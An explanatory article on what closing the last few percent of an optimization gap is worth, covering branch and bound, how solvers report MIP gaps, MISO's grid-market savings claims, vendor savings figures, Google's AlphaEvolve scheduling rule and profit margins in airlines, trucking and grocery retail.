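# What the Last Few Percent of an Optimality Gap Are Worth

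## What an optimality gap is, and what it means to stop short of the best plan

Mathematical optimization uses computation to find the best plan that a set of rules allows, such as the cheapest schedule for a power grid or the shortest route for a delivery van. On large problems, the software often finds a good plan within minutes, but finding the best one, or proving that a plan is the best, can take days or years. Companies therefore tend to stop the search early. The optimality gap is how much worse their plan is than the best possible one, usually expressed as a percentage of cost.

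Opinions differ on what the last few percent are worth. Companies care because their bills are large. Gurobi, which makes a widely used solver (the software that does the searching), has a support page, *What is the MIPGap*, that addresses managers' worry that stopping early means missing savings. Some AI safety researchers have proposed systems that stop short on purpose, because a system that fully optimizes an incomplete objective may do harm that the objective leaves out. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI that paints one car pink on request and then stops, and *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the quantilizer, which picks at random among the better options. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that constraining an AI's capabilities can avert catastrophe, but acknowledge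 that this also limits the value the AI can produce. Both managers and safety researchers need to estimate how much value is lost by stopping short.

### Plans made of yes/no choices

Unit commitment is the daily problem of deciding which power plants to switch on and off to meet demand at least cost. For each hour, the model has a variable for each plant that equals 1 if the plant is on and 0 if it is off. A running plant's output is also a variable, but it can take any value between the plant's minimum and maximum. Supply must match demand in every hour, and a plant that has started must stay on for some time. Starting a plant also costs money, regardless of how much it then produces.

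A problem of this type is a mixed-integer program, or MIP. The task is to minimize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, where x lists the decisions, c lists their costs, each row of A and b represents one rule, and some entries of x must be whole numbers.

There are too many possible plans to try them all. In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren modelled the New England grid with 276 plants over 24 hours. One yes/no choice for each plant in each hour makes 6,624 choices and 2 to the power 6,624 combinations, a number with almost 2,000 digits. Most of those combinations break some rule, but a computer would never finish checking them all.

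Researchers can sometimes find the best plan even when the number of possible plans is enormous. In 2025 William Cook of the University of Waterloo and three colleagues finished proving that their walking route through 81,998 bars in South Korea was the shortest possible. The number of possible routes is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The team's method rules out very large groups of routes without examining any route in them.

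### Branch and bound

The standard way to do this for MIPs is branch and bound, which Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* describes step by step. The solver first drops the requirement that some variables be whole numbers, so that a plant may be, say, 0.6 on. The resulting problem, called a relaxation, is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Dropping a requirement can only add plans to choose from, so the lowest cost in the relaxation is a lower bound on the cost of every real plan.

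If the fractional answer happens to have every plant fully on or fully off, the solver can stop. Usually it does not, so the solver picks a plant with a fractional value and splits the problem into two branches, one with the plant off and the other with it on. Every real plan falls into one of the two branches, and neither allows that plant a value like 0.6. The solver then computes the relaxation of each branch and splits again where necessary, and the repeated splits form a tree.

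An invented example shows how the tree saves work. A small grid has plants A, B and C, and costs are in thousands of dollars. The first relaxation costs 97 with plant A partly on, so the solver splits on A. The relaxation costs 98 with A off and 99 with A on. The solver next splits the A-off branch on plant B. With B on, the relaxation's solution is a workable plan that costs 101, and it becomes the incumbent, the best workable plan found so far. With B off, the relaxation costs 103. Every real plan in that branch costs at least 103, which is more than the incumbent, so the solver discards the whole branch.

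Only the A-on branch is still open, and its floor is 99, so no plan can cost less than 99. This figure is called the best bound, which is the lowest floor among the parts of the tree that could still hold the best plan. At this point the best plan must cost between 99 and 101.

The solver next splits the A-on branch on plant C. With C on, it finds a workable plan at 100, which replaces the incumbent. The best bound stays at 99 because the solver has not yet computed the relaxation for the C-off branch. That relaxation comes to 100.5, so no plan in the branch can beat the incumbent, and the solver discards it. The best bound then rises to 100, which proves that the incumbent is optimal.

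Besides branching, solvers raise the bound by adding cutting planes, which are extra rules that every real plan obeys and some fractional plans break. Suppose three items weigh 7, 4 and 5 and the limit is 15. Together they weigh 16, so no real plan takes all three, and the solver may add the rule that at most two go in. This excludes the fractional answer of three quarters of each item, which the weight limit allowed because it weighs only 12.

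### The true gap and the MIP gap

Write P for the cost of the incumbent, V for the cost of the best possible plan and B for the best bound.

True optimality gap = (P − V) / P

MIP gap = (P − B) / P

Nobody knows V until the search is over, so a solver cannot report the true optimality gap. It reports the MIP gap instead, which it calculates from P and B. Since B is a floor on V, P − V is never larger than P − B. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, by Eldridge, O’Neill and Hobbs, states the same inequality as an amount of money rather than a ratio. The figures for the three-plant example are as follows.

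| Stage of the search | Incumbent | Best bound | True optimum | True optimality gap | MIP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First workable plan | 101 | 99 | 100 | 1/101 = 0.99% | 2/101 = 1.98% |
| Best plan found, not yet proved | 100 | 99 | 100 | 0 | 1/100 = 1.00% |
| Search complete | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A grid operator who stopped at the first workable plan would see a gap of 1.98%, but the actual loss would be half that. One step later, the gap would still be 1%, even though the plan would already be optimal.

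Solvers use different denominators. Gurobi divides by the incumbent, as in the formulas above. SCIP divides by the incumbent or the bound, whichever is closer to zero, according to *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024), so the first row would read 2/99, or 2.02%. The choice makes little difference there, but it matters when the plan is poor. If the incumbent costs 200, the optimum is 100 and the bound is 99, the plan costs 100% more than the best one, while Gurobi's formula gives a gap of 50.5%. The rule that the true optimality gap cannot exceed the MIP gap holds for percentages only when both have the same denominator. When the aim is to maximize something, such as the number of transplants, the incumbent lies below the optimum and the bound above it.

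Many people call the MIP gap "the optimality gap", a name that *Introduction and Concepts*, the opening chapter of a textbook on heuristics for MIPs, describes as slightly misleading because the figure is a worst-case estimate. "Optimal" has a loose meaning too. According to Gurobi's *MIPGap*, the solver stops "with an optimal result" once the MIP gap falls below the gap tolerance, a threshold that the user has set. *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (2025) points out that "solving" a MIP generally means no more than that. So when a company announces a schedule "within 1% of optimal", the 1% is normally an upper limit on the loss, which may be as low as zero.

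Both gaps also measure a plan against a model, and the model has its own errors. The Korean route is the shortest according to estimated walking times. The New England data contain the costs that power plants quoted to the grid operator, which may differ from what the plants spend.

### What is still undone when the search stops

In the American electricity markets that Eldridge and colleagues describe, the scheduling software stops when it has proved that its plan is within a tolerance of the optimum, or when it runs out of time. What the operator loses by stopping depends on how far the search has progressed. *From feasibility to improvement to proof* divides a run into three phases, in which the solver finds a first workable plan, improves it until it has the best one, and then proves that nothing better exists. The solver typically finds the best plan well before it completes the proof,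 as *Learning optimal objective values for MILP* (2024) notes.

The Korean route is an extreme case. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received the data on December 10, 2024, and an hour later had a route of 15,399,990 seconds. The next day he found the optimal route, 15,386,177 seconds, which cut almost four hours, or about 0.09%, from a walk of 178 days. Proving that it was optimal took until March 2025 and about 44 years of processor time, according to the estimate in the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. Had the team stopped in mid-December, they would have had the best route without knowing it was the best. Helsgaun specializes in this one problem, however, and a general solver can't be expected to find the best power schedule as quickly as his program found this route.

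Stopping early therefore gives up a better plan only if the solver is still in the improvement phase. *Introduction and Concepts* describes the switch from improvement to proof as hard to detect while a solver is running, since detecting it would require knowing the optimum. Gurobi's support page mentions runs in which the solver has already found the best plan while the MIP gap is still 40%. The gap also tends to shrink in jumps, because the best bound moves only when the solver has dealt with the branch that has the lowest floor. So a run can stay at the same gap for a long time and then finish with one far below its tolerance.

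### Heuristics and Lagrangian relaxation

Helsgaun's program is a heuristic, a method that finds good plans quickly without proving how close they are to the best. Many heuristics are greedy, meaning they build a plan one decision at a time, take the option that looks best at each step, and never go back. A greedy delivery route goes to the nearest unvisited stop each time, and may end with a long trip to a customer it passed over earlier. Other heuristics use local search, which starts from a complete plan and makes small changes, such as swapping two stops, keeping those that improve the plan until no small change helps. Greedy methods provably reach the optimum for a few problems, and for some others there is a proven limit on how bad their plans can be, but there is no guarantee for MIPs in general.

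Industry uses heuristics anyway because, as *Learning a Large Neighborhood Search Algorithm for Mixed Integer Programs* (2021) observes, production systems often need only a good workable plan in a short time. Solvers also run heuristics inside branch and bound to find incumbents early, since a good incumbent lets the solver discard more branches. *Introduction and Concepts* reports an experiment on SCIP in which switching the heuristics off nearly doubled a measure of how slowly good plans arrive. The solver still reports a best bound, which comes from the tree. A heuristic running alone gives no bound, so a user who gets a plan costing 101 can't tell from the output whether the best plan costs 100 or 80.

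Grid operators long relied on Lagrangian relaxation, a method that lies somewhere between the two. Unit commitment is difficult because the plants' total output must match demand, so each plant's schedule depends on the others. Lagrangian relaxation replaces that rule with a penalty for breaking it, which acts as an hourly price for power. The software can then schedule each plant separately against those prices, which is an easy problem. The separate schedules will not add up to demand, so the software raises the price in hours that fall short, lowers it in hours with too much power, and schedules every plant again.

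Each round yields a lower bound on the total cost, much as a relaxation does in branch and bound. The schedules rarely match demand exactly, even after many rounds, so a heuristic has to repair them at the end to produce a workable plan. Sioshansi and colleagues ran a textbook version of the method, without fine tuning, on their simplified New England problem, for which they also computed the optimal cost of about $8.07 million. Their eleven Lagrangian solutions cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more than that.

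Until the 2000s, Lagrangian relaxation was the only practical method for a grid of that size. Faster computers and better algorithms then made branch and bound usable. Sioshansi and colleagues report that branch and bound typically leaves gaps no larger than those of Lagrangian relaxation in the same running time, and makes better use of extra time. It also copes more easily with plants that don't fit a method that treats each plant separately, such as a chain of hydroelectric dams on one river, where water released by one dam feeds the next. PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, had already switched when they wrote, and the operators in California and Texas planned to follow in 2008.

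## Choosing what to compare against: manual plans, older software or the proven best

Companies usually advertise a saving rather than an optimality gap. The saving is the difference between the cost of their plan and the cost of a baseline plan, such as last year's schedule, a schedule that staff drew up by hand, or the output of older software. The saving is usually much larger than the optimality gap, because the company would keep much of it even if it always stopped the solver early.

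Suppose an airline works out what one month of crew schedules would cost under four ways of planning. The figures are invented.

| Schedule for the same month | Cost | Saving on the row above | Saving as a share of the manual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | $1,000,000 | | |
| Older software | $940,000 | $60,000 | 6.0% |
| Newer software, stopped at its gap tolerance | $905,000 | $35,000 | 3.5% |
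| Proven optimum | $900,000 | $5,000 | 0.5% |

The optimal schedule costs $900,000, 10% less than the $1,000,000 handmade one, so a salesman could truthfully promise savings of up to 10%. Only $5,000 of that $100,000 comes from improving the newer software's $905,000 schedule to the optimum, so a manager who took the 10% as the cost of stopping early would overstate that cost twentyfold. The true optimality gap of the newer software's schedule is 5/905, or 0.55%. If the solver had proved a best bound of $898,000, it would report a MIP gap of 7/905, or 0.77%, and the airline would know that finishing the search could save at most $7,000.

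The headline percentage also depends on the baseline, even when the software is the same. An airline would save 3.7% by switching to the newer software from the older one, but 9.5% by switching from manual planning. If the human planners had produced a better schedule, costing $950,000, the optimum would save 5.3% instead of 10%. In every case, going from the newer software's schedule to the optimum saves $5,000.

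### When the new system also changes the problem

It is harder to tell how much of a saving comes from better optimization when a new system allows plans that the old one ruled out. Suppose two neighbouring utilities each schedule only their own power plants. One burns gas at $60 per megawatt-hour while the other has an idle coal plant that could supply the same power for $20. Each schedule may be optimal for its own utility, but the region still pays $40 too much for every megawatt-hour the coal plant could have supplied. A joint schedule saves that money even if a mediocre solver computes it.

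Write P_old for the cost of the separate schedules, V_sep for the least they could cost while the utilities stay separate, V_pool for the least cost when the utilities share their plants, and P_new for the cost of the joint schedule they end up with. Then

P_old − P_new = (P_old − V_sep) + (V_sep − V_pool) − (P_new − V_pool)

The first bracket is the waste in the old schedules under the old rules. The second is the gain from sharing plants. The third is what the new schedule loses by falling short of the optimum, and it is the only one that measures the last few percent. It is subtracted because a company that stops the search early never collects that money. The size of the third bracket therefore can't be inferred from a total saving of billions.

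### Where MISO's billions came from

MISO, formerly the Midwest ISO, runs the grid and the electricity market in much of the central United States. In 2011 it won the Franz Edelman Award, a prize for applied operations research. In *MISO Unlocks Billions in Savings Through the Application of Operations Research*, Carlson, Chen and colleagues (2012) estimated that the region saved $2.1 billion to $3.0 billion from 2007 through 2010 and would save another $6.1 billion to $8.1 billion through 2020. They credited MISO's new markets for energy and reserves, in which a MIP decides when each power plant should be on.

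The baseline was a region without such a market. *MISO Applies Operations Research to Energy and Ancillary Services Markets*, published by INFORMS, the professional society that gives the award, describes utilities that optimized the use of their own plants and lines at the expense of the larger system. MISO began scheduling the whole region's plants together in April 2005 and added reserves to the market in January 2009. The savings figures come from MISO's own annual study, the Value Proposition.

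That study divides the benefits by cause. *2010 ISO/RTO Metrics Report* (Bear, 2011), a presentation by MISO's chief executive to federal regulators, gives the 2010 figures. MISO (2012) gave the 2011 figures to Missouri regulators. The figures below are grouped into the same categories.

| Benefit, in millions of dollars | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment and dispatch (which plants run, and how hard) | 546–604 | 426–470 |
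| Power plants the region need not build, and demand response | 605–760 | 1,427–1,718 |
| Reliability and, in 2011, compliance | 322–482 | 382–572 |
| Wind integration | 34–42 | 163–196 |
| MISO's own costs | −254 | −248 |
| Net total | 1,253–1,634 | 2,150–2,708 |

Scheduling software directly affects the first row, which made up about a third of the benefits before costs in 2010 and about a sixth in 2011. The amount in that row fell between the two years, while the net total rose by roughly $1 billion. The pattern continued in 2024, when MISO claimed more than $5 billion in benefits, according to *MISO’s value proposition exceeds $5 billion in 2024*, a summary by Great River Energy, a member utility. Sharing capacity accounted for $2.9 billion to $3.9 billion of that, and energy and reserves for less than $1 billion.

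The largest benefits are calculated without a solver. Areas of a big region reach their peak demand at different times, so together they need fewer spare plants than they would separately. In worksheets filed with Kentucky regulators, Midwest ISO (2010) put the necessary reserve at 15.4% of peak demand without MISO and 12.69% with it. At a peak of 98,559 megawatts, the difference is 2,671 megawatts of plant. At $800,000 per megawatt, that avoids $2.1 billion of construction, which it converts to $217 million a year. According to Bear's presentation, the region will get the benefits in the table's second row only once its surplus of plants shrinks. Without them, the 2010 net total falls to between $648 million and $874 million.

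### How much of the dispatch saving is better solving

Even the first row mostly measures the savings from pooling plants across the region. The *2010 State of the Market Presentation* (2017) by Potomac Economics, MISO's independent market monitor, compares the market with "the prior decentralized system" and attributes the savings to switching on fewer plants and choosing the cheapest ones in the region.

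The most careful attempt to measure this is ICF International's *Independent Assessment of Midwest ISO Operational Benefits* (2007), which MISO commissioned and which covers June 2005 through March 2006. Demand, fuel prices and the available plants had all changed since 2004, so ICF could not simply compare the two years. Instead, it simulated the old arrangement under the new conditions. In this simulation, each local area scheduled its own plants, and ICF applied a charge to power that crossed between areas, which it had adjusted until the model reproduced how plants ran in 2004. In a second simulation, ICF removed the charge and scheduled the whole region at once.

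Central scheduling could have saved at most $460 million in those ten months, or 3.8% of production costs, mainly by running coal plants in place of gas plants. Local areas still held their own reserves, which limited the possible savings to $271 million. From records of how the plants ran, ICF estimated that the region actually saved $58 million. In October and December 2005, when gas was extremely expensive, the new market cost $14 million and $43 million more than the simulated old one. ICF attributed this to operators and market participants still learning, and noted that savings in early 2006 came close to what was achievable. It also warned that some features of its model may have made the $58 million estimate too low.

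Reitzes, Fox-Penner and colleagues (2009), in *Generation Cost Savings From Day 1 and Day 2 RTO Market Designs*, followed the same 302 generating units from December 1999 to November 2007 and estimated statistically how the cost of producing a given amount of power changed, after allowing for fuel prices. Costs fell by 2.61% when central scheduling arrived, a saving of about $172 million a year. That lies between ICF's realised figure, $70 million on an annual basis, and its achievable figure of $325 million. Gains were generally smaller, and in one case negative, in areas that congested power lines cut off from the rest of the region, which is consistent with the saving depending on trade between areas. The estimate assumes that the plants would not have become more efficient anyway, so it may be somewhat high, though it also leaves out any gain from better investment.

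Ma, Song and colleagues (2009), in *The Security-Constrained Commitment and Dispatch for Midwest ISO Day-Ahead Co-optimized Energy*, reported that MISO's software scheduled about 1,500 resources in about 15 minutes to a MIP gap of 0.05%. ICF's percentages imply production costs of about $14.5 billion a year, and 0.05% of that is about $7 million. This is a rough upper limit on what finishing the search could save, since fuel prices were unusually high in ICF's period and the market's objective counts more than production costs. It is less than 2% of the commitment and dispatch benefit, and around half a percent of the net total for 2010.

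Better solving can be worth more than that if the alternative is an older method. In the New England test by Sioshansi and colleagues, Lagrangian relaxation lost 0.53% to 1.82%, which on MISO's costs would be $77 million to $264 million a year. This is a rough guess, and probably too high for a tuned version of the method. It isn't part of MISO's published savings, which compare the market with separate utilities and don't count solution quality separately. Improving the model can also save money. In a presentation to federal regulators, Chen (2020) estimated a benefit of $34 million a year from more accurately modeling combined-cycle plants, whose gas and steam turbines can run in several combinations. On these rough figures, that was worth several times as much to MISO as closing the last 0.05%.

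### Percentages from vendors

MISO published enough detail for outsiders to analyze its claim. Software vendors often publish much less. Jeppesen sells a program that builds crew pairings, the sequences of flights that take a crew away from its home base and back. On its product page, Jeppesen puts the direct cost savings for airlines at 3% to 15%, without giving an airline, period, baseline or best bound. In the invented example above, one program saved 3.7% or 9.5% depending on what the airline had used before, so Jeppesen's wide range may reflect little more than differences in what its customers used before. The range also can't show how far the resulting schedules are from optimal. An airline with a bad enough old schedule could save 15% and still have a schedule that costs 5% more than the best one.

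Gurobi's case study *NordStar* has a clear baseline. NordStar, a Russian airline with 10 aircraft, planned its crews by hand until early 2020, when it adopted a scheduling product built on Gurobi's solver. The case study lists lower costs, fewer delays and fairer schedules, but no amounts. Amounts would have been hard to interpret anyway, since the pandemic disrupted air travel within weeks of the launch.

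Splitting either claim into its parts would require keeping the human planners' schedule for one month's flights, running the old and new software on the same flights, and computing a bound. The New England test compared an older method with a proven optimum on a simplified grid. Neither Jeppesen nor Gurobi supplies an equivalent comparison for human planners, so we have only the customer's or the vendor's word for the first and usually largest part, the gain over manual plans.

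### Checks to run on a savings claim

Some of these estimates come from organisations with an interest in the result. MISO estimated its own benefits and paid ICF for its study, and COMPETE, a coalition that campaigned for competitive electricity markets, sponsored the study by Reitzes and colleagues. A sponsor's interest doesn't make a figure wrong, and ICF told MISO that MISO had realised about a fifth of the achievable savings. But independent reviewers sometimes disagree with the organisation that benefits. In comments on a dispute over new power lines, the market's independent monitor objected that the scenario behind MISO's forecast of the lines' benefits did not accurately reflect its members' plans (MISO IMM, 2025).

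Reported savings may also be forecasts rather than results. Carlson and colleagues described the $6.1 billion to $8.1 billion as savings they expected. AIMMS, whose modelling software MISO used, lists the same range among its results as "value achieved through 2020", although a footnote calls it an estimate. The company also lists $2.2 billion of annual benefits in 2014, but that figure covers the whole region, and most of it would not depend on the brand of software. A benefit reported for one year can also rest on older data. MISO's dispatch benefit for 2009, $210 million to $264 million, came from measurements for January to August 2006, scaled up to a full year and adjusted for price changes.

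Other changes often happen alongside new software, and a simple before-and-after comparison attributes their effects to the software too. MISO's reliability estimate has a similar weakness, though it compares places instead of dates. MISO takes the difference in power lost to outages between areas with and without a regional operator, multiplies it by its own demand, and prices each lost megawatt-hour at up to $12,999. The result is as much as $394 million a year. MISO excluded the largest and longest outages, but the method still attributes any difference caused by weather or equipment age to regional operators.

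To value the last few percent, a reader also needs a best bound or a MIP gap. The paper by Ma and colleagues reports one, so a short calculation gives the most that could still be gained. A saving alone, even if accurate and well documented, doesn't show how much is left to gain.

The last check is whether anyone would have published the result if the project had failed. Vendors choose which customers to write about. The Edelman competition selects for success even more strongly, since companies enter projects they are proud of and the judges then pick the best. Its winners show what optimization can achieve when it goes well, but their average savings would be a poor guide to a typical project. The same caution applies to the savings reported from American Airlines and UPS. INFORMS took the MISO figure from MISO's own study, and outside examination greatly changed what that figure meant.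 One case can't establish whether other winners' figures would hold up better or worse. To find out, auditors would have to sample finalists, including those that did not win, rebuild each baseline on the same data as the new plan, and check some years later whether the forecast savings had appeared.

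## Converting a percentage into money and profit

A company can turn an optimality gap into a yearly sum of money with a short formula:

yearly value = C × g × r − K

C is the part of the company's yearly spending that would change if the model's plan changed. The percentage g is the part of the gap that the company closes, measured relative to C, so a company that cuts its true optimality gap from 2% to 0.5% has a g of about 1.5%. The fraction r is the part of the planned saving that remains once people carry out the plan. K is the yearly cost of the extra computers, software and staff.

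Suppose a delivery company spends $200 million a year on drivers and vehicles, and its solver stops at a MIP gap of 1%. Finishing the search could save at most $2 million a year. To estimate the actual saving, the company takes the plans for a sample of past days and lets the solver run on them overnight. The plans become 0.4% cheaper, which is worth $800,000 a year. Drivers sometimes take their own routes and traffic disrupts some plans, so the company expects to keep three quarters of the saving, or $600,000. A faster computer and an engineer cost $250,000, which leaves $350,000.

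A company a quarter of that size would save $150,000 but still pay about $250,000, because the engineer's salary doesn't depend on the number of vans. The project breaks even when C = K/(g × r), which is about $83 million here.

People often overstate C by applying the percentage to the company's whole budget, including costs the software can't affect. Crew software, for example, has no effect on the price of aircraft. The overnight test may understate g, since even a long run may not find the best plan, but the MIP gap is an upper bound, so g in the example lies between 0.4% and 1%. The hardest term to know in advance is r. ICF's estimates for the first months of MISO's market imply an r of only about 0.2.

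### A fraction of a percent at Google's scale

Because K grows slowly with size, a very large company can profit from gains that a small one should ignore. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name, in which large language models write code, an automatic test scores it, and the models build on the best versions. One result was a new rule for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres.

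Every job needs some processor capacity and some memory. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half of its processors are idle, so that capacity is stranded. Borg gives a score to each machine that has room for a new job and sends the job to the machine with the highest score. AlphaEvolve's rule works out the share x of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and the share y of its free memory. The score is

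−(x + y + x/y + y/x)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when x equals y, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use the same fraction of the free processors and the free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 10 processors and 20 gigabytes free, so x and y are both 0.2 and the score is −2.4. Machine B has 10 processors and 8 gigabytes free, so y is 0.5 and the score is −3.6. Borg chooses machine A, which leaves 8 processors and 16 gigabytes for later jobs. Choosing machine B would have left 8 processors but only 4 gigabytes, so some of those processors would probably have stayed idle.

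According to Google DeepMind, the new scoring rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources compared with the rule Borg used before, and by May 2025 it had been running for over a year. Google first compared the two rules in a simulator, on recent workloads that weren't used in the search, and measurements after the launch agreed with the simulation. That makes the figure more trustworthy than a vendor's forecast, although Google is reporting on its own product. Because the figure measures the saving over the old rule, it doesn't show how much capacity is still stranded.

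Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports gains elsewhere in Google's infrastructure, such as a 20% cut in the extra data that its Spanner database writes to storage, but no new figure for job scheduling.

Recovering 0.7% of a computer fleet's capacity is worth $7 million a year for every $1 billion a year the fleet costs. A company that spends $5 million a year on computing would gain $35,000 a year from an equally good rule, which wouldn't pay for the engineers to test it. r matters even for Google, because recovered capacity saves money only if Google has work to run on it or can buy fewer machines.

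Other AlphaEvolve results show how much depends on C. AlphaEvolve made one piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that this code had taken up about a twentieth of that time. FM Logistic, a warehouse operator, used AlphaEvolve to improve its staff's routes for collecting goods by 10.4%, which saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the staff's electric trucks average 10 kilometres an hour, that is about 1,500 hours of driving, or less than one full-time job. The 10.4% is also a poor measure of the last few percent, since Google Cloud describes the older method as making decisions step by step, much like a greedy heuristic.

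### From savings to profit

Managers and salespeople often express a saving as a share of profit, which makes it look larger. For example, a company with revenue of 100 and costs of 97 makes a profit of 3. If its planning software controls 30 of those costs, reducing that 30 by 1% saves 0.3 and raises profit by 10%, from 3 to 3.3.

Each 1% saved raises profit by C/profit percent, which in this example is 30/3, or 10%. This assumes that the company realises the whole saving and pays nothing for it. If it realises only 75% of the saving (r = 0.75) and pays 0.05 for it (K = 0.05), it keeps 0.175, and profit rises by 5.8%.

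The multiplier depends heavily on how profitable the company is. The same saving of 0.3 would add 3% to a profit of 10 and 30% to a profit of 1, so a large percentage increase may mean only that profit is small. For a company that makes a loss, the percentage has no useful meaning.

It also matters whether a saving is compared with operating profit, which is what remains before interest and tax, or net profit, which is what remains after both. *Middle East Disruptions, High Fuel Prices Halve Airline Industry Profitability* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, forecasts that in 2026 the world's airlines will spend $271 billion on labour and make an operating profit of $48 billion and a net profit of $23 billion. One percent of the labour bill is $2.7 billion (53 cents per passenger), which is 5.6% of operating profit but 11.8% of net profit. Airlines pay tax on a saving, so the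 comparison with operating profit is fairer. Both percentages are upper limits for scheduling software, since the labour bill includes mechanics and office staff whose work a crew schedule doesn't affect.

### Profit margins in 2025 and 2026

A profit margin is profit as a percentage of revenue. IATA estimates that airlines had an operating margin of 7.2% in 2025 and expects it to fall to 4.1% in 2026, because war in the Middle East has raised the price of jet fuel by almost 70%. It expects their net margin to fall from 4.2% to 2.0% over the same period. The net margin has never exceeded 5%, according to IATA's *Airline profits hit record high but margins stay thin* (2025).

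Operating margins in American trucking vary widely. The industry's research institute, ATRI (2026), found that in 2025 they were below 1.0% for truckload carriers, which usually fill a truck with one customer's goods, and for refrigerated carriers. Tank carriers averaged 4.0%, while flatbed carriers lost 0.5% of revenue. Less-than-truckload carriers, which combine several customers' shipments in one truck, earned 11.6%, according to Transport Topics' *Truck operating costs rose 3.4% in 2025, ATRI finds*. In parcel delivery, UPS (2026) reported an operating margin of 8.9% on 2025 revenue of $88.7 billion.

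Grocers earn less on each sale. A survey by the American food industry association, FMI (2026), put food retailers' average profit margin at 2.1% in 2025, compared with the 1.7% reported a year earlier (FMI, 2025). About 11% of the retailers lost money. The survey used responses from 70 companies that chose to answer and filings from eight listed ones, so the average may not match the whole industry. Kroger (2026), one of the largest chains, reported net earnings of 0.7% of sales in fiscal 2025, down from 1.8%, mainly because of a one-off charge.

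The last column of the table applies the invented company's saving, 0.3% of revenue, to these margins.

| Business | Profit margin | Rise in profit from saving 0.3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines, 2025 estimate | 7.2% (operating) | 4% |
| Airlines, 2026 forecast | 4.1% (operating) | 7% |
| US truckload carriers, 2025 | under 1.0% (operating) | over 30% |
| US tank carriers, 2025 | 4.0% (operating) | 8% |
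| US less-than-truckload carriers, 2025 | 11.6% | 3% |
| UPS, 2025 | 8.9% (operating) | 3% |
| Grocers in FMI's survey, 2025 | 2.1% | 14% |

Whether a real company could save 0.3% of its revenue depends on how much of its cost the software controls. For trucks, ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) allows a rough check. The average truck cost $2.336 a mile to run in 2025, including 48 cents for fuel, 21.5 cents for repair and maintenance, and 5 cents for tires. These three costs rise roughly with distance and make up 32% of the total, close to the 30% in the example. A plan that moved the same freight with 1% fewer miles would save about 0.75 cents for each original mile, plus any saving on drivers' pay. At a margin of 1%, a carrier with average costs earns about 2.4 cents a mile, so its profit would rise by almost a third. However, a truckload carrier can't shorten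 the trip between its customer's two addresses, so it can mainly cut the empty miles between loads.

The 30 is probably too high for a grocer's delivery routes or staff schedules. Kroger spent 77% of its sales revenue on merchandise, advertising, warehousing and transport, and presumably most of that went on the goods. Software that decides what to stock and how much to order affects more of the cost than software that routes trucks.

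### Can one percent decide who wins?

Figures like these support a common argument that the last percent of optimization can decide competition between companies. The argument assumes that margins are thin enough for a small saving to be a large part of profit, that the saving is real, that rivals lack it, and that it lasts long enough for the company to cut prices, win customers or invest. If any of these assumptions fails, the company may still save money, but it doesn't gain a lasting lead.

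Margins are thin for airlines, truckload carriers and grocers, but much less so for UPS and the less-than-truckload carriers. A thin margin also leaves a company exposed to every other change in its costs. IATA expects the airlines' fuel bill to rise by $98 billion in 2026, which is 36 times as much as 1% of their labour bill. Crew schedules are unlikely to decide whether an airline survives such a year unless it is already close to failing. American trucking companies responded to their own downturn by cutting non-driver staff by 7.8% and trucks by 2.4%, but most sectors still earned very little. ATRI's figures suggest that prices and freight volumes were the main cause, since freight rates stagnated while costs rose.

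A percentage in a brochure may not be a real saving, because the baseline may be weak and operations may lose part of the gain. Savings and profit also don't always move together. UPS put the savings from reorganising its network in 2025 at $3.5 billion, equal to 44% of its operating profit for the year. Yet its operating profit in the last quarter fell from $2.9 billion to $2.6 billion. The company was closing buildings and cutting jobs as it deliberately carried fewer parcels for its largest customer, so revenue fell along with costs. Kroger took $2.5 billion of charges on its automated network for fulfilling online orders, more than twice its net earnings for the year. That network consisted of warehouses, not scheduling software, but the case illustrates that K can be larger than the saving.

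The assumption that rivals lack the same saving looks weaker, because anyone can buy a solver, and American Airlines even sold its crew software to competitors. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced on July 9, 2026 that any company could buy access to AlphaEvolve. One early user was Kinaxis, which makes supply chain planning software for other companies, so its improvements can reach several competitors at once. *Stats and Facts from FMI's Signature Operations Benchmarking Report* (Markenson, 2026) reports that most grocers already use data analytics for tasks such as restocking and pricing, and that nearly a third use AI for them.

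Companies that buy the same software can still end up with different plans. An AlphaEvolve customer has to supply a working program to start from and an automatic test that scores every new version, and a company that knows its own costs accurately can write a better test than a rival that doesn't. A company that builds its own tools may also get a head start. Google had been using its scheduling rule for more than two years when AlphaEvolve went on general sale. By then Google had also published the formula, so anyone could copy it, though it was tuned to Google's own mix of jobs.

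There is little evidence on whether a lead lasts. ATRI's insurance figures give one small example. In 2024 truckload fleets with more than 1,000 trucks paid 4.8 cents a mile less for insurance than fleets with 26 to 100 trucks, and a year later they paid 3.1 cents less. Part of the change came from higher prices for the largest insurance policies, not from small fleets learning from large ones. The figures are averages for groups of fleets, so they don't show whether the same companies stayed ahead. A proper test would follow individual companies' costs for several years before and after they adopted better planning software, and compare them with the costs of similar companies that didn't.

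The value of a lead depends heavily on how long it lasts. For the company with a profit of 3, an advantage of 0.3 a year that rivals match after one year is worth 0.3 in total. If they need five years, it is worth 1.5, or half a year's profit. To keep a permanent lead from optimization, a company would have to find new improvements at least as fast as its rivals copy the old ones.

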